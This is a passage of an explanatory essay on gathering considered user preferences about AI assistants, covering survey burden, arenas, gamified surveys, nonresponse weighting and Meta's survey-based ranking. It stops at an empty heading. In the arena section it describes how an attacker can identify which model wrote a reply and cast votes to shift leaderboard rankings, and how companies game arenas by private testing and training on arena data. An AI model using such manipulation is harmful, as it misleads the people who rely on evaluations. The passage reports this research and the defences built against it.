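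The total length of a study matters to people as well. In *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates*, 51 of 67 participants said they would prefer fewer days in a future study, while 34 would prefer fewer questionnaires a day. People use an assistant indefinitely, so if a designer asks about each conversation, users have no date to look forward to when the questions will stop.

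### One question at a time

Stephen Intille and colleagues shortened each request to a single question on a smartwatch, such as "Feeling stressed now?", with the answers "Yes", "Sort of" and "No". Reading the question and tapping an answer takes three or four seconds. In early studies of up to four weeks, people responded at higher rates than they did to ordinary phone questionnaires, even though the watch prompted them several times as often.

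Intille's group has since tried this for a year (Ponnada, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal User Engagement with Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (μEMA)*). The 177 young adults analysed received watch prompts four times an hour on most days, and hourly phone questionnaires of 18 to 23 questions in four-day bursts. Over the year, a participant could expect 16,740 interruptions from the watch and 1,440 from the phone.

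| Measure | Single question on the watch | Questionnaire on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Share answered of prompts delivered | 80.0% | 70.7% |
| Share answered of prompts scheduled | 63.4% | 63.7% |
| Burden after six months, from 19 (least) to 95, among those who finished the year | 39.3 | 44.0 |

The watch has no advantage in the second row, which includes prompts that never arrived because the device was off or in do-not-disturb mode. People found the watch only modestly less burdensome, even though it interrupted them nearly 12 times as often. The single questions helped most with people who disliked the questionnaires. Among participants whom staff had removed for answering too few questionnaires, the odds of answering a watch prompt that arrived were 2.25 times the odds of completing a phone questionnaire.

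The results probably make both methods look better than they are. The analysis included only people who had stayed for at least six months, after passing a trial period. They could earn up to $100 a month for the phone questionnaires and $20 for wearing the watch. The burden scale also left out loss of privacy, one of the main burdens of judging an AI conversation.

The study supports having an assistant ask one question and then stop, as long as the user can trust that no second question will follow. It doesn't support asking four times an hour. People can tell immediately whether they feel stressed, but the café owner can't decide in three seconds what the assistant should have told her in January. If she can answer a question that fast, her answer will usually be an immediate rating.

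### A survey in use

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, applies several of these lessons in a survey. It shows the question "How is Claude doing this session?", which the user can answer with a rating or dismiss. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company receives only the rating, not the conversation.

After the rating, a separate message may ask whether Anthropic can look at the session transcript. If the user agrees, the software uploads the transcript, including its source code, after removing only recognisable access keys, and Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. She can also decline, or choose "Don't ask again" to stop these requests. Anthropic says it cannot use the ratings or these transcripts to train its models. Clicking a thumbs-up button, by contrast, sends the company the whole conversation. Because the rating and transcript requests are separate, a user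 can spend two seconds on a rating without disclosing her work.

Users can set the probability that the survey appears, from 0 to 1, or turn it off. Both controls are in the configuration settings, where a programmer can easily find them, but an assistant for café owners would need to show them with the question itself. The survey is on by default, and choosing "Don't ask again" stops the requests for transcripts but not for ratings. A fixed probability also ignores how useful a reply would be, so the survey is as likely to appear in a session with a familiar kind of task as in one where the software tried something new.

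The survey measures immediate satisfaction. Anthropic calls it a "simple product satisfaction metric", and the question is about a session that is still going on. A programmer who gives a high rating doesn't yet know whether the code will fail next week. Anthropic could use average ratings to detect that a new version annoys people, but not that a version people like writes code they later have to replace.

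The same design could collect a user's considered preference while disclosing little more about her. By default, Claude Code stores session transcripts on the user's own computer for 30 days. Two weeks after a session, the software could show her the saved transcript, ask whether she is still happy with the work, and send Anthropic only the new rating.

Another of the company's surveys already asks people to look back. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a tool that administrators can use to survey their organization's staff about Claude. Each survey takes about 90 seconds and appears once per person, either between tasks or after a reply, and people can dismiss it. The first default question asks for the most valuable thing they have done with Claude recently and how they could tell that it improved the outcome, so it collects evidence only of good results. Administrators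 can also export the answers with each person's email address, so employees may hesitate to say that Claude wasted their time.

### A monthly question budget

No study has established how many questions an assistant's users will tolerate, so the amounts in this example are invented. Suppose a developer lets its assistant interrupt each user with questions up to three times a month, for no more than three minutes in total. Suppose also that volunteers in a pilot study found a minute of questions about as bad as one unsuitable answer, so a 20-second question counts as 0.33 of an unsuitable answer. The table shows what the assistant could ask the café owner in April if her replies are right 90% of the time.

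| Question | Time | Cost | Value per use × expected uses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or friendly letters? (60% sure) | 20 s | 0.33 | 0.30 × 5 = 1.50 | Ask when she next wants a letter |
| Blunt or gentle criticism of plans? (70% sure) | 60 s | 1.00 | 0.20 × 8 = 1.60 | Ask on a day when she isn't discussing a plan |
| Short or long answers? (95% sure) | 20 s | 0.33 | 0 × 40 = 0 | Don't ask |
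| Trains or flights? (50% sure) | 20 s | 0.33 | 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 | Wait until she plans a trip |
| What should the assistant have told you in January? | 90 s | 1.50 | Mostly benefits other users | Ask, because she agreed to it |

The question about criticism takes a minute because she has to read two sample replies. Together with the other two questions the assistant asks, it takes 170 seconds, which leaves ten seconds. Once she starts planning a trip, the question about trains is worth at least 0.40, and the assistant would normally ask it. In April, though, she has already had three interruptions, so the assistant has to guess her answer.

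A strict monthly limit can exclude a question that is long but valuable. The limit that Wang and colleagues set for each conversation excluded some preferences that were worth asking about, and they suggest letting a budget accumulate. The developer could carry unused time over for a month or two, so that a user who has answered nothing since February can spend five minutes on a serious decision in April.

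The January question needs a different rule because the café owner spends the time answering it and other people get most of the benefit. If the developer just added up the benefits, it could justify almost any number of questions. With a million users, a gain of two millionths of a suitable answer per person would outweigh her 90 seconds. Limiting how much each person is asked prevents this, and the developer should also work out how many replies it needs.

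Suppose a developer wants to know whether most people who recently made a serious decision with its assistant's help would rather have had a more sober answer, and 55% of them would. About 780 replies would give it an 80% chance of detecting that majority with the usual statistical test. If one person in ten replies, it has to ask 7,800 people. If the whole group is 100,000 people, that is one in 13, and the rest don't need to be asked. This calculation accounts only for chance error, and the result may also be biased because those who reply may differ from those who don't.

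The developer should decide beforehand how many users to ask. If it checks the result every day and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, it will too often find a majority that doesn't exist. A developer that wants the option to stop early can use a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence at each check than a single test would.

Individual users need a stopping rule too. The software could stop asking for three months after a user dismisses two questions in a row, and each question could include a button that switches them all off. The developer could test the three-minute allowance by randomly assigning users one, three or six minutes. It should compare how many people in each group switch the questions off, how quickly they answer and how often they choose the middle option. If people in the six-minute group answer faster and choose the middle option more often as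 the months pass, six minutes is too much, even if they reply as often as everyone else.

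## Using games to collect preferences

A monthly question budget limits the burden of answering, but people spend time on games willingly, so a designer might collect more judgments by making answering enjoyable. One way is to design a game in which players' moves express their preferences. Another is gamification, which adds points, badges or a story to an ordinary survey. The third is to offer a comparison that people enjoy for its own sake, as many do when they set two AI models against each other. In each case, the designer has to check whether what makes the task fun also changes the answers.

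### Guessing a stranger's taste

Severin Hacker and Luis von Ahn's *Matchin* (2009) describes an online game for ranking pictures.

1. The software pairs two players and shows both the same two pictures.
2. Each player clicks the picture that she thinks her partner would prefer.
3. If they click the same picture, both score points.
4. The software combines the clicks from many such pairs into a ranking of all the pictures.

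Tens of thousands of people played the game and made millions of judgments. Its questions don't feel like survey questions, and each click takes little effort.

But a player who wants to win should ignore her own taste whenever she thinks it is unusual. Suppose 100 people play the game with a warm answer and a sober answer to the café plan. Sixty prefer the sober answer, but 80 believe that most people prefer the warm one. Those 80 will click the warm answer, so the developer will record 80% support for an answer that only 40% prefer. Players' own tastes probably still influence their guesses. Hacker and von Ahn could usually predict a player's gender from their clicks on a specially chosen set of pictures, which would be impossible if everyone guessed the same way.

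Matchin is a form of output agreement, in which players score when their responses match. The best-known example is the ESP game, in which two people type words for the same image until they agree on one. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, show that these games bring out what players know they have in common. A bird expert who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because her partner may not know the species. Similarly, the café owner knows that her rent is a quarter of her sales, but a partner who doesn't know this has no reason to prefer the sober answer.

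Honest answers can still be the best strategy. With two options, according to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), this requires that a player's partner be more likely than not to share her view, whichever view she holds. A player who knows she is in the minority doesn't meet this condition. If 70% of partners click the warm answer, she scores 70% of the time by clicking it and 30% of the time by clicking the one she prefers. Players can also earn the maximum by all agreeing to click the left-hand option, which gives the developer no information.

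Other scoring rules avoid some of these faults. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) explains that players who want to match quickly make little effort and enter common words first, and that rewarding rare matches encourages more effort. In a game about AI answers, two players might score more points for agreeing that the assistant "never asked where the sales forecast came from" than for agreeing that it was "unhelpful".

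In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each person gives her own view and predicts how others will answer. Views that turn out to be more common than people predicted are rewarded. Suppose players predict that 20% will choose the sober answer, and 30% do. Choosing it then scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41, while choosing the warm answer scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Under Prelec's assumptions, honesty is a good strategy even for someone with an unusual opinion. But an honest opinion can still be hasty, like the café user's sincere thumbs-up in January.

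### Arenas where people compare models

Public model-comparison websites are the largest playful source of AI preference data. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. She can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after she votes. LMArena described the format as a tournament. In June 2026 Arena reported over 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

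A model's rating comes from the formula already described for reward models, on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A model rated 400 points above another is favored to win by 10 to 1, and a model rated 50 points above wins about 57% of the time. When *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) fits such ratings to Arena data, it counts a tie as half a win for each model and drops the "both are bad" votes. If the café user voted "both are bad" because she thought both answers flattered her, her vote would not affect that ranking.

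Voting blind prevents her from favouring a famous company. But she knows no more about the rent than when she rated the January answer, so her vote is still an immediate rating. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly argues that these votes tend to reward answers that seem helpful and do little to enforce factual accuracy, honesty or safety.

The result also depends on who votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) introduces HUMAINE, a leaderboard that records voters' backgrounds, and reports that preferences between models varied more with age than with ethnicity or politics. Voters aged 55 and over declared a tie in 12.5% of comparisons, and those aged 18 to 34 in 9.7%. The paper calls this indecisiveness, but the older voters may have been more willing to admit that two answers were equally good. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also finds substantial disagreement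 in LMArena's data, where some groups of votes favour one model and others favour its rival.

A few enthusiasts may also cast a large share of the votes. *3D Arena* (2025) reports that 8,096 people cast 123,243 votes on a site for comparing computer-generated 3D objects, with a median of eight votes each. Based on the paper's figures, the 3.7% who voted more than 50 times could have cast between about an eighth and nearly two-thirds of the votes, though the paper interprets the voting data as evidence of broad participation.

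Voters' standards can change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* argues that people have become harder to please, based on the fact that many models in the arena are fixed versions. This makes early and late ratings harder to compare. In April, the café owner might rate her January answer lower partly because she has seen better answers since, even if she has learned nothing about the café that counts against it.

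Presentation affects votes too, though it is hard to say how much of this is bias. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studies votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. It cites earlier findings that preferences vary with an answer's length and position, though the pattern depends on whether a person or a model is judging. It also notes that adjusting LMArena's ranking for length and formatting had changed the results, but could not show whether style was misleading voters or making answers better. For example, bold type might help the café user find a warning about rent, or it might make a thin answer look thorough.

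Asking for reasons might reduce the influence of style. *SocialArena* (2026), which compares models at role-playing, required evaluators to justify every preference, and the longer reply won only 51.05% of the time. But the replies were short and the evaluators also had detailed criteria, so asking for reasons may not explain the result.

Arenas also attract people who want a particular model to win. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker could identify, with over 95% accuracy, which model had written a reply, then vote for or against that model. In an offline simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings on a site without defences. The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on countermeasures that make such attacks much more expensive.

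Companies can gain an advantage without casting false votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million comparisons and found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance error had a standard deviation of 10 rating points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

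They also tested the effect of training a model on arena data. As the share of arena data in the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test drawn from the same kind of prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers see this as evidence that companies can tune models to the arena without improving them in general. OpenAI ran a similar risk when it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train and to test the GPT-4o update.

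A company can also invite people to compare things for fun. Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party* asked users of its image generator to choose the more beautiful of two pictures according to their own taste, and let them skip pairs. Unlike Matchin players, they didn't have to guess a partner's preference. This method suits pictures because viewers can see everything they need to judge them, which isn't true of a business plan.

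### What games do to surveys

Gamified surveys add game elements to ordinary questions. NCVER's *Increasing survey engagement* lists points, leaderboards, missions, role-playing, narration, competition and rewards. Keusch and Zhang's *A review of issues in gamified surveys* found that most studies reported more fun, interest or satisfaction. The effects on behavior were less clear, including whether respondents finished, skipped questions or answered with minimal effort.

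Later, smaller studies show the same pattern. *Game On* (2025), a student thesis, randomly assigned 203 participants to either a plain survey or a version with progress bars, rewards, feedback and a storyline. People given the gamified version spent significantly longer on it and wrote more words per question, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people finished or how many questions they skipped. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The extra words may also reflect the storyline more than careful thought about the questions.

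*Gamification of Online Surveys* reports a test of a survey for teenagers and young adults with 60 participants. Participants found the gamified version more fun, spent longer on it and were more willing to use it, but its response rate was lower. A developer who needs 780 replies gains little from a more enjoyable survey if fewer people start it. In an online experiment, Gopal and Lang found that people enjoyed a gamified survey more and answered it more attentively, though the effect on attention varied with personality. Attentive people may still lack the facts they need to answer well.

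Some game elements make the answers less reliable. *Effects of gamification on participation and data quality* (2013) compared three gamified versions of a market-research survey with the industry's standard format in a study of over 600 people. It describes elements that compromised the data and design changes that fixed this while keeping the motivational benefit. Designers therefore need to test each element separately, since a progress bar and a prize may affect answers differently.

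### How points reward the wrong answer

A scoring rule can make careful thought a losing strategy. Suppose a game gives a point whenever a player picks the answer that most people pick. She earns a point 65% of the time if she glances at a question for 5 seconds, and 80% of the time if she reads it carefully for 60 seconds. In ten minutes she would earn, on average, 78 points by glancing or 8 by reading carefully. A countdown clock would discourage careful thought more directly.

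Streaks for matching other players' answers discourage unusual opinions. If ten matches in a row earn a 50-point bonus, a player with nine matches gives up her chance at the bonus by clicking an answer that she likes and others don't. A streak for playing every day brings the café owner back on days when she has learned nothing new about the assistant's advice, so she has no basis for a better judgment than before.

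*GameLabel-10K* (2024) shows how a real game handled these problems. Players of *Armchair Commander*, a mobile strategy game, could earn in-game currency by comparing pairs of AI-generated pictures instead of watching an advertisement. Because taste has no correct answer, the software checked players' attention with pairs in which one picture came from an entirely different prompt. It paid players according to their accuracy on these checks, which rewarded attention without rewarding a particular taste, and removed those who did badly.

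Over three weeks, 188 players supplied nearly 10,000 usable labels, at an estimated cost of $8 in lost advertising. Sixteen players did almost half of the labeling. Some players chose ties even when one picture was clearly better, so the software stopped offering that option. Weighted by the number of labels each player supplied, average accuracy on the checks was 83%. If players guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they guessed about a third of the time. According to the paper, many probably didn't read the prompts closely. It suggests a timer to prevent hasty answers, though players could still wait without reading.

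Rewards may also replace people's own reasons for taking care. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children, all of whom liked drawing, a certificate for drawing pictures. Judges rated those pictures lower than the ones other children drew. One to two weeks later, the children who had expected the certificate spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others did. Drawing in nursery school is very different from reviewing an AI's answers, but someone who would have reread an old answer out of curiosity may skim it to earn points.

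### An illustrative review game

There is almost no direct evidence on games that collect considered preferences about AI assistants. Matchin ranked pictures, arenas collect immediate votes, and the survey experiments were about other subjects. The following game is therefore an untested illustration. It is meant to motivate players through curiosity about how their own judgment has changed, rather than through points.

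1. In April the assistant offers the café owner the game. If she accepts, the software randomly picks three answers, each at least a month old, from her conversations about serious decisions. She can swap any that she doesn't want to revisit.
2. It shows her only the date and subject of each, and asks her to predict how she will rate it from 1 to 5 for how well it served her, given what she knew then.
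3. She rereads each conversation and rates the answer, with no time limit. The software hides her original rating.
4. After the third rating, she sees her original ratings, predictions and new ratings together.
5. She decides whether to send the new ratings and predictions to the developer. The conversations are not included.

Her last screen might look like this.

| Conversation | Rating at the time | Prediction | Rating after rereading |
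|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January: is the café plan sound? | Thumbs-up | 4 | 2 |
| 9 February: letter to the landlord | Thumbs-up | 4 | 5 |
| 20 February: choosing a card reader | Thumbs-down | 2 | 2 |

She remembered the January answer fondly, but when she reread it, she noticed that the assistant had accepted her rent figure without question. She also saw that the letter had protected her deposit, which she had forgotten. The developer can use the gap between her prediction and her rating as a sign of what rereading added to her memory of the answer. The game should include both answers she liked and answers she disliked, or she may think its purpose is to make her find fault.

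Reading three 400-word answers takes about five minutes, which is more than the monthly allowance suggested earlier. The assistant should therefore offer the game only when she has unused time, or leave it in a menu for her to find. Making a prediction could also influence her rating, since someone who has predicted a 4 may hesitate to give a 1.

Adding a score would make that worse. The table shows what several common rules would encourage her to do.

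| Rule | How she could score well |
|---|---|
| Points for an accurate prediction | Give the rating she predicted, whatever she thinks on rereading |
| Points for each changed judgment | Reverse her original ratings |
| Points for agreeing with other players | Guess what most people would say |
| A bonus for speed | Rate the answers without rereading them |
| A streak for daily play | Review answers before she has learned anything new |

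Forecasters often use a quadratic score, which rewards honest probabilities when they can't affect the outcome, as with rain. It would not fix the first rule, because a user controls the outcome she is predicting. Suppose she predicts whether she will give an answer a thumbs-up. If she states a probability *p*, her score is 1 − (p − o)², where *o* is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. If she thinks the chance is 70% and says so, she can expect to score 0.79. But she can score 1 by stating 100% and then clicking thumbs-up, whatever she thinks of the answer.

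### A trial of the game

A trial has to separate the effect of playing from the effect of rereading. *Gamified online surveys* (Aubert, 2023) describes a similar experiment, designed to separate the effects of gamification from those of learning loops. The developer could randomly offer users one of three versions. The first group rereads and rates three old answers. The second does the same and then sees how its ratings have changed. The third plays the full game, which adds predictions beforehand. If the second and third groups rate similar answers differently in the first round, the predictions are influencing the ratings, because neither group has yet seen how its ratings have changed.

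The developer should calculate the share who finish out of everyone who received the offer, because counting only those who start would leave out anyone the game put off. If 10% finish the plain version, detecting a rise to 13% would take about 1,800 people in each group. The trial should run for at least three monthly rounds, because a game may be popular only while it is new.

Users could finish more games without giving more considered ratings. To test for this, the developer could pay a random sample from each group to return a few weeks later, spend an hour checking the facts behind one of the old answers, and then judge it again. The game works if its ratings match these slower judgments better than the plain version's do, or match them equally well while more people finish. If they match no better than the original thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings did, the game is only a more enjoyable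 way to collect immediate ratings.

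## Correcting for who answers and checking the result

Suppose a developer sends a delayed review prompt to 1,000 people who made a serious decision with its assistant's help. Of these, 800 are content with the advice and 200 regret following it. The regretful users have more to say, so 20% of them reply, compared with 5% of the content ones. The developer receives 40 replies from each group and concludes that half of its users regret the advice, although only a fifth do.

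This is nonresponse bias, which occurs when people who answer differ from those who don't in the thing being measured. Asking more people doesn't reduce it. If the developer asked 100,000 users, it would receive 8,000 replies, and half of them would still express regret.

Surveys can also understate regret. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020) found that satisfied users of a large recommendation system were more likely to answer its surveys. If 20% of 800 content users replied but only 5% of 200 regretful ones did, the developer would receive 160 content replies and 10 regretful ones, and would estimate regret at 6% instead of 20%.

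Unprompted ratings leave even more room for this error because few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for programmers, clicked thumbs up or thumbs down in about 2% of conversations. Some users may not know they can give a rating. Frik, Bernd and colleagues examined feedback forms in 32 products for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) and listed being hard to find among the common faults.

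### Weighting the replies

The usual correction gives each reply a weight of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that a person like the one who sent it would reply. The estimated share with regrets is then

Σ(y / p) / Σ(1 / p)

where *y* is 1 for a reply that expresses regret and 0 for any other. In the example, each contented reply gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and each regretful reply a weight of 1/0.20 = 5. The 40 contented replies then stand for 800 people and the 40 regretful ones for 200, which gives the true share of 20%.

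But the developer can't do this calculation, because it doesn't know how many of the 920 silent users are content and so can't know that 5% of content users replied. It has to estimate *p* from something it can see about everyone, such as how often each person uses the assistant. The table shows a different invented case, in which such an estimate is enough.

| | Daily users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
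| People asked | 500 | 500 |
| True share with regrets | 10% | 30% |
| Response rate | 20% | 4% |
| Replies | 100, of which 10 express regret | 20, of which 6 express regret |
| Weight of each reply | 5 | 25 |
| Estimated number with regrets | 50 | 150 |

Regret appears to be 13% (16 of 120 replies) before weighting and 20%, the true figure, after it. The correction works because, within each column, regretful and content people reply at the same rate. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. The 120 weighted replies are only about as informative as 67 unweighted ones, and one careless click by an occasional user counts as much as five replies from daily users.

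Frequent users seem more willing to answer. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about AI assistants, 81.4% of people who finished were daily users, compared with 28.7% of those who gave up partway. Satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly between the two groups, but only 20 of the people who gave up had rated it.

Suppose that in the first case regret is equally common among daily and occasional users, so only a person's opinion affects whether she replies. Both groups then have a response rate of 8%, every reply gets the same weight, and the estimate stays at 50%. The developer would see no sign of a problem, because daily users would make up the same share of the people who replied as of the people it asked.

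TikTok has used weighting on a large scale. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe a model that predicts whether a viewer will answer a survey shown between videos, based partly on how many surveys she has answered before. They weighted the answers by the inverse of this prediction, then used them to train a second model to predict what viewers think of videos. Among the quarter of viewers least likely to answer, weighting raised the chance that the second model would rate a disliked video as more likely to be disliked than one that wasn't, from 71% to 86%. These figures cover only reluctant viewers who did answer, so they don't show how well the model works for people who never do. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may answer at random, which weighting can't fix.

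### Learning about people who don't reply

A developer that chooses at random whom to invite knows who didn't reply and can compare them with those who did. If it waits for volunteers, it doesn't know how many people considered answering. It can also vary how much it encourages people to reply. Suppose it offers a random half of the people a small payment, which raises the response rate to 15% among content users and 30% among regretful ones. Regret will appear to be 33% in that half and 50% in the other. Since the two halves have the same true share of regret, the gap shows that opinion affects who replies, provided that the payment doesn't change what people say.

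To estimate the true share, the developer can put a lot of effort into getting answers from a few of the silent users. In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed interviewing in person a random sample of the people who had not answered a postal survey. In the first example, the developer would choose 92 of the 920 silent users at random, write to each personally and pay them for their time. If they all answered, about 16 would express regret. Each of those 16 represents ten silent users, so the estimate is 40 + 160 = 200 regretful users out of 1,000, or 20%. Chance could move this by about seven percentage points either way, much less than the original error of 30 points. The method puts a heavy burden on the 92 people but doesn't bother the other silent users.

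It is difficult to get non-respondents to answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of experts on when machines might match human abilities, describes one attempt. The researchers randomly chose 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email, but only three responded. One person who declined, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, told them that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". He declined because of his opinion on the survey's subject, so weighting the responses by age or profession could not have made up for his absence.

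When follow-up fails, the developer can still calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the true share. With 40 regretful replies and 920 people silent, regret could be as low as 4%, if every silent user is content, or as high as 96%, if none is. A range this wide is useless, but it narrows as the response rate rises, and a rate of 80% would leave a range of 20 percentage points. The developer can also narrow it by assuming that neither regretful nor content users are more than four times as likely to reply as the other group. The true share must then lie between 20% and 80%, and in this case it is right at the edge of that range.

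Earlier sections suggested comparing randomly assigned versions of an assistant to cancel out luck. This also cancels nonresponse bias, but only if the version doesn't affect who replies. Suppose 20% of users regret the advice under both a sober version and a warm one. The sober version's users reply at the original rates, so regret appears to be 50%. The warm version's regretful users feel awkward about criticising an assistant that was kind to them, and only 10% of them reply. Regret appears to be 33%, so the developer would wrongly prefer the warm version.

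### Extending a few answers to everyone

Even after these corrections, the developer has answers about only a tiny fraction of conversations. To use those answers in deciding how the assistant behaves, the developer needs to predict what everyone else would have said.

In a 2026 post on its engineering blog, Meta explains how it does this for Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos.

1. Each day the software randomly selects some viewing sessions and asks one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5.
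2. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse.
3. It reduces each answer to a yes or no and trains a small model to predict it. The small model's inputs include predictions that the main ranking model already makes about each viewer and video.
4. The small model then estimates, for videos nobody was asked about, the probability that a viewer would be satisfied. The feed modestly promotes videos with high estimates and demotes those with low ones.
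5. Meta compares the new feed with the old one in an online test.

The third step makes sparse answers usable. A large model trained from scratch would need far more than the thousands of answers Meta collects each day. The main ranking model has already learned a great deal from viewers' behaviour, so the small model only has to learn how that relates to survey answers.

Meta previously used simple rules to guess viewers' interests. When the rules identified a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The share of matching videos found rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. (Social Media Today reported a rise from 48.3% to more than 70%, which appears to combine the old rate of viewer agreement with the new overall accuracy.) In online tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings became 5.4% more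 common and low ones 6.84% less common, while total engagement rose by 5.2%.

These tests show that the survey answers also applied to people who had not been surveyed. They are weaker evidence that the feed became better for those people, because Meta adjusted the feed to suit one survey question and then measured the result partly with survey ratings. Meta also says it still has to reduce bias in how it samples and delivers the survey.

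Researchers have tried similar methods with assistants. In *Large scale hybrid approach for predicting user satisfaction with conversational agents*, Park, Yuan and colleagues used feedback that Amazon's Alexa requested from its users to help predict satisfaction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. The researchers used only 291 strong preferences to train a small model on about a dozen features of the answers, such as unwarranted personal assumptions. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of people it had not been trained on. A language model that judged the answers directly predicted 59.6% correctly, and it chose the personalised answer much more often than the users did.

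For the café owner's assistant, the features might include whether the user sought approval, whether the assistant questioned her figures and how likely she was to complain. The small model could learn from a few hundred April reviews that people with untested forecasts often wish the assistant had asked more questions. But it can only learn from what the features record, so if none of them shows whether an answer dealt with the rent, the model can't learn that this was what mattered.

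### Whether "matches your interests" is a considered preference

Meta asks its question while people are watching, so the answers are immediate ratings, even though the question is about viewers' interests and not just whether they enjoyed the video. Reflection might change little about someone's rating of a gardening clip. But a man who is trying to stop gambling could truthfully answer that a betting video matches his interests very well and still wish that the feed would never show him another. Of the four targets described earlier, he needs a standing rule. The café user, too, would probably have said in January that the warm answer matched her interests.

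Another group at Meta looked for a better question. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They added each set of answers to a model that already used people's past behaviour to predict whether they would return the next day.

| Question added to the model | Accuracy in predicting return |
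|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Does the video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| Was the video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to come back for more posts like this? | 83.0% |

The second row shortens the question that Reels uses. Answers to the shortened question didn't significantly improve the prediction, although Meta says that ranking videos with its Reels model improved retention. Both can be true, because a better feed may bring people back even if a single answer doesn't predict who will return.

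The researchers call the question in the last row Retentive Relevance. They used its answers to predict answers for other videos in much the same way, but changed a video's position only when they were fairly confident in the prediction. They promoted a video if the estimated probability of a positive answer was above 0.76 and demoted it if the probability was below 0.38. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. An assistant's developer could likewise act only on fairly certain predictions.

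People answering this question predict their own behaviour, which isn't the same as saying what they approve of. The gambler may know he will come back without approving of it. An answer that settles the café user's question for good would be worth her time and give her no reason to return, so failing to predict return isn't a reason to reject a question about value. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results cover only short periods and don't establish longer-term value to users. They weighted the answers for nonresponse and checked that respondents then resembled other users in age, region and activity, but this check couldn't detect differences in opinions that weren't recorded.

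### Recommending what people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on targeting more considered preferences. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. Participants also marked which articles they felt inclined to read now or save for later. From these marks, the researchers trained one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

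They then recruited 6,488 new people, who reacted to 42 of the articles without being asked about their ideals. The software recommended one of the remaining ten to each person, using the actual model, the ideal model or chance. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so that the later ratings didn't come only from people who wanted to read it. The table compares the two models for the 2,504 people who would have received different recommendations from each. All rows but the first use a seven-point scale.

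| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt that the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company that counted clicks would have chosen the actual model, even though people thought the ideal one served them better. The experiment also shows that a system can estimate ideals without asking each user, which keeps the burden low. But participants gave all these ratings in one session. They may have felt better off after reading about personal finance because they think they should read about it, and nobody asked them a month later whether it had helped.

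Other researchers have applied the idea to whole feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) ranked tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them. A variant that broke ties using hostility towards political opponents produced the least angry and partisan feed of those tested. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked people's own feeds by values they had rated important in a questionnaire, then asked 141 participants whether they could tell which feed reflected a given value.

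*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When the participants designed a feed for an imaginary person, they chose better sources and found the result more satisfying. The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one.

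### Asking some people again

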